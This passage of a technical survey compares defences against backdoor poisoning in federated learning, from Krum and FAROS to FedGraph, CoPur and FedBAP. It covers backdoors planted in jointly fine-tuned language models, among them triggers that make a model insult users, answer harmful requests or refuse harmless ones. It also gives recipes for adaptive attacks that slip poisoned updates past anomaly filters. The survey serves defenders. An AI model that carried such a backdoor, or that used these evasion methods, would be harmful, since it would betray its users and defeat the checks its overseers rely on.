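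In *MULTIKD* (AAAI 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested both defences against Opt-GDBA and proposed their own, in which the server corrects the averaged model after each round with a small set of clean, labelled graphs. The participants' models serve as teachers and the averaged model as the student. On the clean graphs, the student learns to give the right labels, to focus on the same nodes as the teachers, and to match how that focus changes from layer to layer. Some teachers contain the backdoor, but Zhang and colleagues expect them to behave normally on graphs without a trigger.

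Each cell gives the success rate of Opt-GDBA, followed by main-task accuracy.

| Dataset | No defence | Certified vote | FedTGE | MultiKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 82.3% / 72.9% | 35.6% / 62.9% | 34.7% / 72.5% | 0.5% / 69.4% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 80.1% / 70.4% | 74.0% / 68.2% | 23.7% / 70.4% | 0.1% / 69.4% |
| DD | 78.5% / 71.3% | 62.0% / 60.4% | 72.6% / 65.5% | 6.8% / 75.1% |
| AIDS (molecules) | 44.6% / 99.1% | 37.2% / 95.1% | 17.0% / 91.9% | 1.1% / 99.5% |

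The figures for the certified vote are far above the zero that Yang and colleagues reported on PROTEINS and DD. They don't contradict the first theorem, which gives no protection to graphs with narrow margins. The number of subgraphs could explain part of the difference, since ten changes can switch at most a third of the votes with 30 subgraphs but could switch all of them with ten. The re-test may also count graphs that the vote would get wrong without any trigger. The vote also lowers accuracy by about ten points on PROTEINS and eleven on DD.

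FedTGE did better than the vote on three of the four datasets, although it was designed for classifying nodes. Defences made for other kinds of data gave mixed results. FLAME, for example, cut the attack's success rate to 12.3% on PROTEINS but left it at 77.6% on DD.

MultiKD has by far the lowest attack success rates, with a maximum of 8.6% across the four attacks in the study. Some of these figures look too good. On NCI1 the model is wrong about three times in ten, so one would expect it to put many triggered graphs in the target class by mistake. A success rate of 0.1% makes sense if Zhang and colleagues counted only graphs that the model classified correctly without the trigger, or if nearly all its errors are on graphs that belong to the target class. The result is also surprising because distillation and extra training on clean graphs helped so little in Yang and colleagues' tests.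 MultiKD intervenes in every round, which may help, but its designers ran these tests themselves.

MultiKD also requires the server to hold clean data and have access to each participant's model, so it couldn't run in the many federations that encrypt updates to give the server access only to their sum. Zhu, Mao and colleagues address this in *Fend for Yourself! Backdoor Purification in Federated Graph Learning* with GBHINDER, which needs no trusted server. Each honest participant downloads the global model and cleans it, using what it learned in earlier rounds as a reference. This would suit three companies that don't trust whoever runs the server, but the reference is reliable only if the backdoor wasn't already in the model during those rounds.

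Attackers have also continued to adapt their triggers. *FGLBA* generates a separate trigger for each target node from the node's features and neighbourhood. Good results against random triggers, such as FedTGE's on Amazon Photo, may therefore not hold against newer attacks.

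## Choosing a defence for the server

A server can only check what participants send it. In horizontal federated learning, the updates are all versions of the same model, so the server can compare them with each other. In vertical federated learning, the embeddings describe different things, such as shopping baskets and devices, so the server can at most look for contradictions between them.

### Replacing the average

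The simplest defence for updates is a different way of combining them. Let $w_j^k$ be the value of parameter $j$ in participant $k$'s update, with $n$ participants in all. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately (or the midpoint of the two middle values):

$$w_j = \text{median}\big(w_j^1, \dots, w_j^n\big).$$

The trimmed mean drops the $m$ smallest and $m$ largest values and averages the rest,

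$$w_j = \frac{1}{n-2m} \sum_{k=m+1}^{n-m} w_j^{(k)},$$

where $w_j^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest value and $m$ is the number of malicious participants the server expects.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates. Each one gets a score,

$$s(k) = \sum_{i \in N_k} \lVert w^k - w^i \rVert^2,$$

where $N_k$ contains the $n-m-2$ updates closest to update $k$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores the others. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

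Suppose eight honest participants send 1.0 for one parameter and two attackers send −20. The mean is −3.2, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum's choice with $m = 2$ are all 1.0.

If the attackers send 0.5 instead, they are close enough to the rest to pass many filters. The median would still be 1.0, but only because the honest values are identical, which doesn't happen in practice. Suppose the honest values are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, which also average 1.0. The rules then give these results:

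| Rule | Attackers send −20 | Attackers send 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean, $m=2$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Krum, $m=2$ | 0.9 or 1.1 (a tie) | 0.6 |

The median is the same in both columns because it depends only on how many values lie on each side, so the attackers gain nothing by sending a more extreme value. But when they send 0.5, all three robust rules end up further from 1.0 than the plain mean does. Krum does worst, because the two identical values lower the scores of the updates near them. The attackers can also repeat this small shift every round.

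Krum has another weakness in large models. If honest updates differ by about 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is about 10. An attacker who changes one parameter by 1, a hundred times the usual difference, increases that distance only to about 10.05. The median would filter out this change because it is computed separately for each parameter. In 2018, El Mhamdi and colleagues combined Krum with a variant of the trimmed mean.

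### When honest participants' data differ

All these rules rely on honest updates resembling each other. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several defences, both when participants held similar data and when their data differed. It used 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and drew ten of the 100 for each round. The attack, BadNets, adds a small patch to training images and gives them the target label. Each cell below shows the average backdoor success rate over the last 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, followed by main-task accuracy. FLTrust weights each update by how closely its direction matches that of an update the server has trained on its own clean data.

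| Defence | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 99.1% / 87.3% | 97.9% / 85.8% |
| Krum | 4.9% / 76.9% | 1.3% / 44.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 3.5% / 84.9% | 56.1% / 78.8% |
| FLAME | 3.5% / 84.1% | 93.4% / 78.0% |
| FLTrust | 64.7% / 81.6% | 88.6% / 77.9% |

Multi-Krum and FLAME nearly eliminate the backdoor when participants' data are similar, but they let much of it through when the data differ. Krum still blocks it then, but halves the model's accuracy. The accuracy probably drops because Krum adopts a single participant's model each round, and that model has learned mainly from the classes that participant holds.

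Differences in data can also make an attack less successful. The LP attack, which poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor, had a success rate of 97.1% against Multi-Krum with similar data and 20.5% with different data. Still, the right-hand column is more relevant for three companies with different customers, where the outlier may be the only company that has seen a new kind of fraud.

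### A reference model and an auditor

A server with its own trustworthy data can judge each participant separately. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this with a public dataset that covers every class.

The server trains a reference model on part of the public data. It runs the data through this model and records, for each sample, the input, the activations of the last convolutional layer and the probability of the sample's class. It then trains an auditor on these records. The auditor is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single kind of data and flags whatever falls outside it.

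When an update arrives, the server loads its parameters into the reference model, runs the public test samples through it and passes the new records to the auditor. Let $h_i$ be the percentage of records the auditor flags for participant $i$. The server accepts the update if

$$h_i \le h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\, \lvert h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}} \rvert.$$

Here $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{train}}$ are the percentages the auditor flags for the original reference model on the test and training parts of the public data. Raza and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

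They tested this with three devices, one of them malicious, and eight kinds of poisoning, from swapped labels to updates with reversed signs. For heartbeat classification, the threshold was 25%. The honest devices scored between 9.7% and 22.1%, and the attacker between 47.7% and 100%. For human activity recognition, the threshold was 30%. The honest devices scored up to 23.5%, and the attacker at least 81.2%.

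This is one of the few defences tested on a federation as small as the bank's. Because it doesn't compare participants, it doesn't need an honest majority or several similar attackers. But the margin isn't wide, since one honest device came within three points of the threshold. The attacker's lowest score came from swapping the labels of two of the five heartbeat classes, and swapping fewer labels might have gone unnoticed.

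Raza and colleagues acknowledge that small amounts of poison can pass and that the method doesn't suit applications where new classes keep emerging, such as intrusion detection. Fraud changes in much the same way. None of the eight attacks was a backdoor with a trigger. The method would probably miss one, because the public data don't contain the trigger and so the model would behave normally on them.

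Larger models take more computation to check, because each check runs a participant's entire model on the public test data. The paper, however, describes the computation as depending only on the number of participants.

### FAROS

A server with no trusted data needs a better way to compare the updates. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier defence, Scope, in which the server enlarges differences between updates before looking for suspicious ones. The server normalises each update and raises every entry to a power $\varphi$, keeping its sign. With $\varphi = 2$, entries of 0.1 and 0.5 become 0.01 and 0.25, so the larger is 25 times the smaller instead of five times. This makes a backdoor concentrated in a few parameters easier to detect.

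Scope uses a fixed power. In FAROS, the server first measures how much the updates scatter. It computes each update's cosine distance from the average (a measure of how far apart their directions are) and takes the variance $D_t$ of these distances. The power for round $t$ is then

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\, e^{-\kappa D_t},$$

where $\kappa$ determines how quickly the power falls as the scatter grows. If the updates agree closely, the server uses a high power to find small differences. If they scatter widely, it uses a power close to 1, which lowers the risk of excluding honest participants with unusual data.

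The server next picks a core set of participants whose updates have the smallest total distance to all the others. It averages the core set's updates, keeps a fixed number of updates closest to that average, and combines their original versions into the new model.

The experiments had 200 participants with differing data, and the server drew 20 of them per round. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. In model replacement, the attacker sends an enlarged backdoored update. In constrain-and-scale, the attacker trains the model to stay close to the previous global model. In edge-case PGD, the attacker also limits the distance from that model, and uses rare images that honest participants are unlikely to have.

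| Attack | No defence | Multi-Krum | Scope | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 65.2% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Constrain-and-scale | 13.9% | 26.8% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Edge-case PGD | 63.7% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 2.7% |

Against constrain-and-scale, Multi-Krum was worse than no defence at all, presumably because it selected the attacker's carefully placed updates and discarded honest ones.

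FAROS's lead over Scope is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper's text gives different figures. Against edge-case PGD, the figure for FAROS is 4.67% in the text and 2.67% in the table. On handwritten digits, the text gives 5.78% for FAROS and 6.12% for Scope, while the table gives 3.78% and 16.12%. If the text is right, FAROS beats Scope by less than half a percentage point on both datasets. The running times also differ, implying an overhead of either 3% or 14% over plain averaging.

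An attacker might also exploit the adjustable power by having one participant send a very different update, which increases the scatter and lowers the power, while another sends a subtle backdoor. The experiments don't include such a decoy.

### FedGraph

The core set in FAROS is based on the assumption that participants who agree closely are probably honest. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FedGraph* that close agreement can be a sign of collusion, because attackers who plant the same backdoor train towards the same goal. Model consistency-based defence checks for a similar sign in a single participant's updates over time.

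FedGraph is a defence for organisations that fine-tune a large language model together using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters (about 17 million for a model with 7 billion). Its graph connects the participants with each other. FedGraph doesn't defend models that learn from graph data such as payment networks.

The server connects two participants in a graph if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each participant with three numbers: how many neighbours it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else. The server uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, to look for a group that has similar numbers and contains more than half the participants. It ignores the updates of everyone outside that group.

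Chen and colleagues report these numbers for two cases, each with ten participants, four of them malicious. In both cases, each attacker's only neighbours are the other three attackers. The six honest participants are all connected to each other in one case and have no neighbours in the other. Either way, their numbers are nearly the same as one another's, and they form the majority cluster. The method therefore depends on an honest majority at least as much as on collusion among the attackers.

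In a task where the backdoor makes the model reply with insults, FedGraph caught 95.5% of the malicious updates on average and excluded 2.3% of the honest ones. FLAME caught fewer than a fifth of the malicious updates and excluded about half of the honest ones.

According to the abstract, attack success consistently fell below 10%, but the results include several exceptions. Attacks meant to change a sentence's sentiment label still had success rates between 29% and 50%. The rates were about as high without the trigger, so the trigger had probably stopped working. With only two labels, the model will often give the attacker's label by chance. The more serious exceptions are a 21% success rate for one jailbreak attack, which makes the model answer harmful requests, and 18% for an attack that makes it refuse harmless ones.

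The language models in these tests also performed poorly. Their perplexity, roughly the number of words across which a model's prediction is spread at each step, was 353 with FedGraph and over 100,000 with the other methods compared. Results from such damaged models may not carry over to a usable system.

A lone attacker has no other attackers to resemble, and FedGraph detected it only 30% to 40% of the time. Even without a defence, though, a lone attacker's backdoors had an average success rate of only about 10%. With three attackers, one backdoor succeeded 34% of the time despite FedGraph, about as often as without it.

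Several attackers could also hide their similarity. Suppose they start with identical updates and each adds separate random noise that is $r$ times as long as the update. The similarity between any two of them falls to about

$$\frac{1}{1+r^2},$$

which is below 0.8 once $r$ exceeds 0.5. Chen and colleagues varied the number of attackers and the amount of poison, but didn't test this.

FedGraph added about 20% to the time per round in a test with 50 participants, where the server has to compare 1,225 pairs.

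Neither FedGraph nor FAROS helps much when one of only three companies is the attacker. FedGraph relies on similarity between attackers, and here there is only one. FAROS relies on similarity between honest companies, but two honest companies with different customers may be no more similar to each other than either is to the attacker.

### What secure aggregation hides

All the server-side defences described so far require the server to see each participant's update. Many federations prevent this because an update can reveal something about the records it was computed from. They use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

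In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a random number for every parameter. One adds it to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose the three companies' true values are 1, 1 and −20. The bank and the shop agree on 37, the bank and the payment company on −5, and the shop and the payment company on 12. The server then receives

$$1 + 37 - 5 = 33, \qquad 1 - 37 + 12 = -24, \qquad -20 + 5 - 12 = -27.$$

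The random numbers cancel in the sum, which correctly comes to −18. But the value of −20 no longer stands out, and the median of the three received values, −24, is meaningless. Krum, FAROS, FedGraph, FedTGE and the auditor also fail because the random numbers hide the individual values. The certified vote over subgraphs is unaffected because it works on the finished model.

The server can still add noise to the sum. FedGraph tested heavy noise of the kind used for differential privacy, a formal limit on what a model can reveal about its training data. This noise stopped every backdoor but left the language model writing gibberish. In FAROS's comparison, Weak-DP, which limits the size of updates and adds milder noise, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 4 to 16 points and still let 16% to 25% of the attacks succeed.

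Participants can also use cryptography to prove that an update is within a size limit without revealing it, or to compute a median together on encrypted values. Both take more computation, and a size limit doesn't stop an attacker who sends a value within it, such as 0.5. The three companies therefore have to decide whether they trust the server or each other less.

### FedBAP: defending from the participants' side

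FedBAP avoids much of this conflict because honest participants carry out most of the defence. The server needs only averages of what participants send, so FedBAP should in principle be compatible with secure aggregation, although Yan and colleagues don't test the combination.

Halfway through training, each participant searches for the trigger an attacker might have planted. For every class $y_t$, it looks for a small patch that makes the current model give that answer:

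$$\min_{M, \Delta}\; \ell\big(w\big((1-M) \odot x + M \odot \Delta\big),\, y_t\big) + \lambda \lVert M \rVert.$$

The mask $M$ determines which pixels of the image $x$ change, and $\Delta$ contains their new values. The factor $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large patches. A planted trigger is a shortcut to the target class, so the patch for that class should be unusually small. Each participant keeps its smallest successful mask. The server averages these masks and keeps the pixels where the average is at least 0.5.

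Each participant then finds the pattern for this area that most disturbs its model's internal representation of an image. It adds the pattern to its own images and trains on them with the correct labels. The model learns not to rely on whatever appears in that spot. As it learns, the loss on these images falls and the training has less effect, so the server increases the weight $c$ of that loss:

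$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{\delta\,\beta}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the latest loss divided by the previous one, $\beta$ is the recent average of that ratio, and $\delta$ sets the size of the step.

In nine tests with different data, which combined three attacks with two datasets and two types of network, the average backdoor success rate was between 0.4% and 2.8%. Without the increasing weight, the success rate in the BadNets test went back up to 97.3%. The carefully chosen pattern mattered much less, since a random one gave 2.3% instead of 1.6%.

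Main-task accuracy was three to nine points higher than without a defence, which Yan and colleagues attribute to more robust training. A simpler explanation may be that participants train more, since once the defence starts they make ten passes over their data in each round on top of the usual two. The experiments don't include plain averaging with the same amount of training. On Fashion-MNIST, where the defence ran for only the last 15 of 100 rounds, accuracy was one to two points lower than without it.

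The search for the mask also takes a lot of computation. If participants run it as printed, it needs 100 passes over the data for each class, which is 1,000 passes for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100. A fraud model with two classes would need only 200.

The step size $\delta$ is harder to choose. Yan and colleagues raised it from 1 to 3 when they varied the share of malicious participants under A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger to the current model. With 40% of participants malicious, the backdoor tended to return at values below 3, and accuracy fell noticeably at 4. A real server doesn't know which attack it faces, so it can't tune $\delta$ to the attack in this way. The weight $c$ also depends on losses that participants report, so a malicious participant can distort it by reporting false ones.

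### Why embeddings need a different approach

The bank can't take a meaningful median of a shop's embedding and a payment company's. One might have 16 numbers and the other 64. Even if the lengths match, the fifth number may reflect the price of a basket in one and the age of a device in the other. Two companies with identical data could also train bottom models that arrange the same information in a different order. A large distance between two companies' embeddings is therefore not evidence that either company is dishonest.

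The bank can't inspect the companies' bottom models either. In *FILTER*, a recent defence against backdoors in vertical systems, Hu, Chen and Wang say that the server's lack of control over the entire model is a particular difficulty. Chen, Xiang and colleagues write in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* that existing defences typically disguise the labels during training or prune the model when it is in use.

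The bank can check the embeddings against each other because the information in them overlaps. For example, an expensive basket, a new device and an account with a small balance may rarely occur together in genuine data. If the shop's embedding doesn't fit the other two, the bank can try to estimate what that embedding should have been. P-GAN's autoencoder filter discards such records from training, but at prediction time the bank has to decide on every payment, so it needs a way to repair the embeddings.

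### RVFR and CoPur

In *CoPur*, Liu, Xie and colleagues call this repair feature purification. They consider a small fraction of compromised participants who, after training, send arbitrary embeddings or none at all. Such an attack changes only the attackers' blocks of the joint vector.

The server first trains an autoencoder $R$ on joint vectors to learn which combinations are normal. For a received vector $h$ with blocks $h_1, \dots, h_M$, it then looks for a normal vector that differs from $h$ in as few blocks as possible:

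$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{l} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert h_i - l_i \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert R(l)_i - l_i \rVert \le \delta.$$

If a company sends nothing, the server leaves its block out of the first sum and fills it in from the others.

The distances in the first sum aren't squared, which limits how far one dishonest company can move the result. Suppose each company sends a single number, and the three numbers are always equal for genuine payments. The bank sends 1.0, the payment company sends 1.2 and the dishonest shop sends 9.0. The total distance is smallest when all three repaired values are 1.2, the median. Squared distances would give the mean, 3.7, which is much further from the two honest values. So the idea behind the median also works in the vertical case, once the server knows how the embeddings relate to each other.

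Choosing the value with the smallest total distance to the values sent doesn't work with only two companies. If one sends 1.0 and the other 9.0, every value in between has the same total distance of 8, and the server can't tell which company is lying.

Having three companies doesn't by itself guarantee exact repair either. When $g$ of the $M$ companies are honest, exact repair is guaranteed only if any two different normal vectors differ more in every group of $g$ blocks than in the remaining blocks. With three companies and one attacker, two normal vectors that differ in one block must differ more in the other two combined. Two payments that differ only in the basket's contents violate this condition, because the bank and the payment company see no difference between them.

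This is a serious limitation, because the bank works with the shop to learn what the bank doesn't already know. Purification can correct the shop only where its information overlaps with the others'. If the shop lies about something only it can see, the false vector may look normal. *RIP*, a paper on detecting malicious participants one at a time, makes the related criticism that CoPur can leave behind malicious influences close to the normal combinations.

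A theorem in the *Supplemental Material for CoPur* shows that purification leaves an honest vector unchanged if the autoencoder can rebuild it to within $\delta$, so the defence needn't reduce accuracy on familiar payments. A new kind of fraud may fall outside that limit, and the server could then alter it to look like something familiar. The defence also adds computing time because the server has to solve the minimisation again for each prediction, which is about twelve times a second on average at a million payments a day.

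In *RVFR*, Liu, Xie and colleagues apply a similar idea to training as well as prediction. They try to recover the subspace of clean features, a smaller set of directions that accounts for the features' normal variation. Training on repaired features is meant to stop a backdoor from forming, while repair at prediction time deals with later tampering. But if the poison is common enough to shape the recovered subspace, the server will learn to treat it as normal.

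Neither method transfers easily to graphs. Yang and co-authors explain that in vertical graph learning, the embeddings of connected nodes depend on each other, which makes it hard to learn a suitable subspace. One fake edge can change the embeddings of several accounts at once, in ways that are consistent with one another.

### VFLIP

VFLIP, the voting defence by Cho and colleagues, also relies on overlap, because its autoencoder predicts each company's embedding from the others'. The server replaces any embedding it rejects with one that the autoencoder rebuilds from the remaining ones. The votes require six predictions per payment with three companies and twelve with four, which should be quicker than solving a minimisation for each payment.

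According to Cho and colleagues, an attacker must give up much of his success rate to get past the autoencoder. VFLIP reduced accuracy a lot in the re-test by Zhao and colleagues, perhaps because the participants held naturally different features, whereas two halves of a photograph share many colours and outlines. If that is the reason, VFLIP may also do poorly for the bank and the shop.

Before choosing a defence, the bank could train an autoencoder on data from a trusted period, hide the shop's embeddings and measure how well the other parties' embeddings predict them. If the predictions are poor, the server can't repair the shop's embeddings without losing much of what the shop contributes.

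### The options side by side

| Setting | Defence | What it needs | What it stops | Known failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Median, trimmed mean, Krum | Individual updates; for the last two, an estimate of the number of attackers | Extreme values | Small, repeated shifts; honest participants with different data |
| Horizontal | Reference model and auditor | Individual updates; trusted data for every class | Heavy poisoning, even by one of three participants | Small amounts of poison; new classes |
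| Horizontal | FAROS | Individual updates; an honest majority | Backdoors in enlarged or constrained updates | Attackers who form the most similar group |
| Horizontal, language models | FedGraph | Individual updates; an honest majority | Most backdoors planted by several accomplices | Caught a lone attacker only 30–40% of the time |
| Horizontal | FedBAP | Much extra training by honest participants; only averages at the server | Backdoors that use a small patch | Backdoor can return if the step size is too small |
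| Vertical | RVFR, CoPur | Overlapping features; more than two participants | Corrupted embeddings from a few participants | False embeddings that fit the others; graph data |
| Vertical | VFLIP | Overlapping features; at least three participants | Triggers that make an embedding inconsistent with the others | Large loss of accuracy in a re-test |

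## Testing whether a defence holds

The first tests of a defence usually come from its designers, and later tests can go very differently, as they did for the certified vote over subgraphs. The bank should therefore run its own tests on a simulation of its federation, in roughly this order:

1. Train the model with no attack and no defence, and record its accuracy. Then add the trigger to some test records and record how often this clean model already gives the attacker's answer.
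2. Run known attacks, first without the defence and then with it. An attack that fails on an undefended model can't show that the defence works.
3. Design an attack against this particular defence and run it.
4. Vary the number of malicious participants and how much the participants' data differ.
5. Repeat each setting several times with different random starting values, and report the spread.
6. Run the defence with no attacker present and compare the accuracy with that of the clean model.

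The last step is cheap, so a bank in a hurry could do it early and drop any defence that ruins the model.

### What each measure can answer

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the model still do its job? | Main-task accuracy |
| Does the attacker get the answer he wants? | Attack success rate, compared with the clean model's |
| How much of the poison does the filter catch? | Recall |
| How much of what it removes is really poison? | Precision |
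| How much honest data does it remove? | False-alarm rate |
| How much poison does the model still learn from? | Poisoned share of the data that remain |

Suppose the bank has 50,000 training samples, of which 10,000 carry poison. Its filter removes 90% of the poison and 5% of the clean data, so it discards 9,000 poisoned samples and 2,000 clean ones. Its recall is 90%, its precision 82% and its false-alarm rate 5%. The poisoned share of what remains is

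$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 38{,}000} \approx 2.6\%.$$

If the attacker only wanted to lower overall accuracy, the filter has probably removed most of the problem, but the 1,000 poisoned samples that remain could still plant a backdoor. A wrong label on an ordinary record competes with the correct labels on thousands of similar records, but clean records don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so nothing in the other 38,000 samples contradicts what the model learns about it. The poisoned samples may also be concentrated in one class. If there are ten equally common classes and all 1,000 samples carry the same target label, they make up about a fifth of that class.

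Attackers often poison less than 2.6% of the data. VILLAIN's attacker, for example, poisoned 1% of the embeddings. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested defences on CIFAR-100, including Spectral Signatures, which removes images whose internal features look unusual. When the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data, or about 250 of the 50,000 training images, the backdoor succeeded 41% of the time on average even with this defence.

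The tenth of the poisoned samples that get past the filter are also the ones that look most like clean data, rather than a random selection. Their trigger could be weaker as a result, or they could all be of a type that the filter can't detect. To find out, the bank has to train the model on the 39,000 remaining samples and measure the attack success rate.

### BackFed: many attacks and defences under one set-up

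*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) implemented 14 backdoor attacks and 17 defences in one software framework and tested a representative selection under the same conditions. The CIFAR-10 tests had 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and the server selected ten of the 100 each round. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds.

The table compares two ways of planting the same fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. In the repeated attack, malicious participants poison their data whenever the server selects them. In the single attack, they all attack in one round and send enlarged updates. Success rates are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack period. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained from scratch with the defence and no attacker.

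| Defence | Repeated attack | Single attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 68.2% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Robust learning rate (RLR) | 11.3% | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% | 10.2% |

A test with only one of these attacks would have picked the wrong defence for the other. The trimmed mean stops the single attack and does nothing against the repeated one, while Krum does the opposite. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, which attracts Krum. (On handwritten characters, Krum stopped both.)

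RLR does poorly in the last column, though it looks good in the others. Even its 11.3% makes it look better than it was, because the backdoor had reached 100% at some point during the run.

The trimmed mean probably didn't worsen the repeated attack as much as the table suggests. Dao and colleagues found that a low server learning rate slows a backdoor down but makes it last longer. With plain averaging, the backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack stopped, compared with 20 with the trimmed mean, so different learning rates may explain part of the gap.

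Some published claims about attacks also did not hold in BackFed. The distributed backdoor attack, which splits the trigger among participants, was originally reported to beat a shared trigger. In BackFed it succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, against 58.2% for the shared trigger, and it failed almost completely on handwritten characters. In the original tests the attackers acted together in the same rounds, whereas BackFed's server selected participants at random. A setup in which three companies all take part in every round is closer to the original tests.

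Two attacks meant to make backdoors last longer, Neurotoxin and Chameleon, depended on whether the malicious participants shared the same training data. The published code for A3FL let pixel values go outside the valid range. Correcting this weakened the attack considerably, though it still reached a 96.9% success rate against plain averaging.

Recall can be misleading without the other measures. BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3% of the malicious updates from IBA, an attack that generates its triggers with a neural network, but it also flagged 99.1% of honest updates in rounds without an attacker. Its precision under attack was 13.5%, slightly below the roughly 15% that a filter would achieve by flagging every update.

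Multi-Krum had no false alarms in rounds without an attacker, but only because the researchers gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which wouldn't be available to a real server. Even with this information, similar recall came with very different outcomes. Multi-Krum caught 83% of malicious updates with the fixed trigger and 82% with IBA, but the backdoor succeeded 12% of the time with the fixed trigger and every time with IBA. In both cases, about 3% of the updates it accepted in rounds with an attacker were malicious.

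That remaining 3% does not fully explain the 100%, because IBA's triggers already worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning began. To that extent the attack is evasion, which no filter on updates can prevent. A tester who didn't try the triggers on the clean model would have missed this.

BackFed is a preprint, and Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their implementations may contain errors. Their text sometimes disagrees with their tables. For example, they write that Multi-Krum reduced the success rate of an attack with rare images to below 20%, but the table gives 35.4%. The figures here come from the tables.

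### What published tests leave out

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Most of the papers cover centrally trained image models. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. The five attacks researchers used most often, and the five defences they most often chose for comparison, all date from 2021 or earlier. About 5% of the papers report how long the defence takes to run.

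By the review's own count, 58% of papers (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences) test against attackers who know the defence, although its introduction says that researchers "almost never" do so.

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About 30% relied on MNIST, around half divided the data evenly among participants, and about 40% used simple attacks such as flipped labels. Only 4% reported results for individual participants.

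Khan and colleagues also showed how much the choice of dataset matters. When a fifth of participants were malicious, a model that used the trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. The small loss on MNIST is due more to how easy the digits are to classify than to the defence.

Abad and colleagues also found that a defence's performance depended on the dataset, in experiments with 2,798 successful runs and more than 170 days of computing. Two defences, PDB and NAD, gave the best results on MNIST and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, PDB failed completely and NAD severely damaged the model's accuracy. Only Metasift, which looks for clean training data, kept accuracy useful (roughly 66% to 80%) and the attack success rate at 1% or less. But on CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced accuracy to about 12%. The team used every defence with its default settings, which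 probably makes some of them look worse than they would after tuning.

Neither review gives the bank much information about payment records, which are tables of numbers and categories. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) recommends testing on images, text and tables, because conclusions from one easy type of data may not hold for another. The bank should at least include payment records in its tests.

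### Writing an adaptive attack

A filter that stops existing attacks may not stop an attacker who plans around it. Koh (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, reported this for centrally trained models. Common anomaly filters stopped many existing attacks, but three new attacks got past a broad range of filters because they were designed to produce only poisoned data that would pass. Some filters failed when the poisoned points were placed close together.

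The same idea gives a recipe for testing any filter that computes an anomaly score $s$ and rejects whatever exceeds a threshold $t$. The tester adds the score to the attacker's objective:

$$\min_{D_p}\; L_{\text{attack}}(D_p) + \lambda \sum_{i \in D_p} \max\big(0,\; s(h_i) - t\big).$$

$D_p$ is the poison, $h_i$ is the filter's input for poisoned record $i$, and $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the attack succeeds. The second term penalises only scores above the threshold, since the attacker gains nothing by making the poison look more normal than necessary. If he can't see the real filter, he trains a copy on his own data.

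The tester fixes $t$ on clean data, then tries a range of values for $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker ignores the filter and may lose most of his poison to it. At a very high value all the poison passes but may be harmless, so a low detection rate alone doesn't prove that the attack succeeded. The worst case for the bank usually lies between these extremes, so the tester should train the model with the filter in place at each value and report the greatest damage. P-GAN's filter has not been tested this way.

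Some filters use clustering or a ranking and have no smooth score to minimise. The attacker can then slide his update towards the honest average,

$$w' = \alpha\, w_{\text{mal}} + (1-\alpha)\, w_{\text{hon}},$$

and search for the largest $\alpha$ that the server still accepts. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, broke Krum in this way with one malicious participant out of 20. The backdoor succeeded 97.3% of the time on CIFAR-10.

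### A filter that failed: Multi-Metrics

Fenaux and colleagues' attack on Multi-Metrics follows the recipe closely. Multi-Metrics scores each update by its distance from the others, combining three distance measures, and keeps the 30% with the lowest scores. Huang, Li and colleagues, who designed the defence, reported a backdoor success rate of 3.06% under the most difficult attack they tried (*Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, 2023).

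The adaptive attacker trains his updates to minimise

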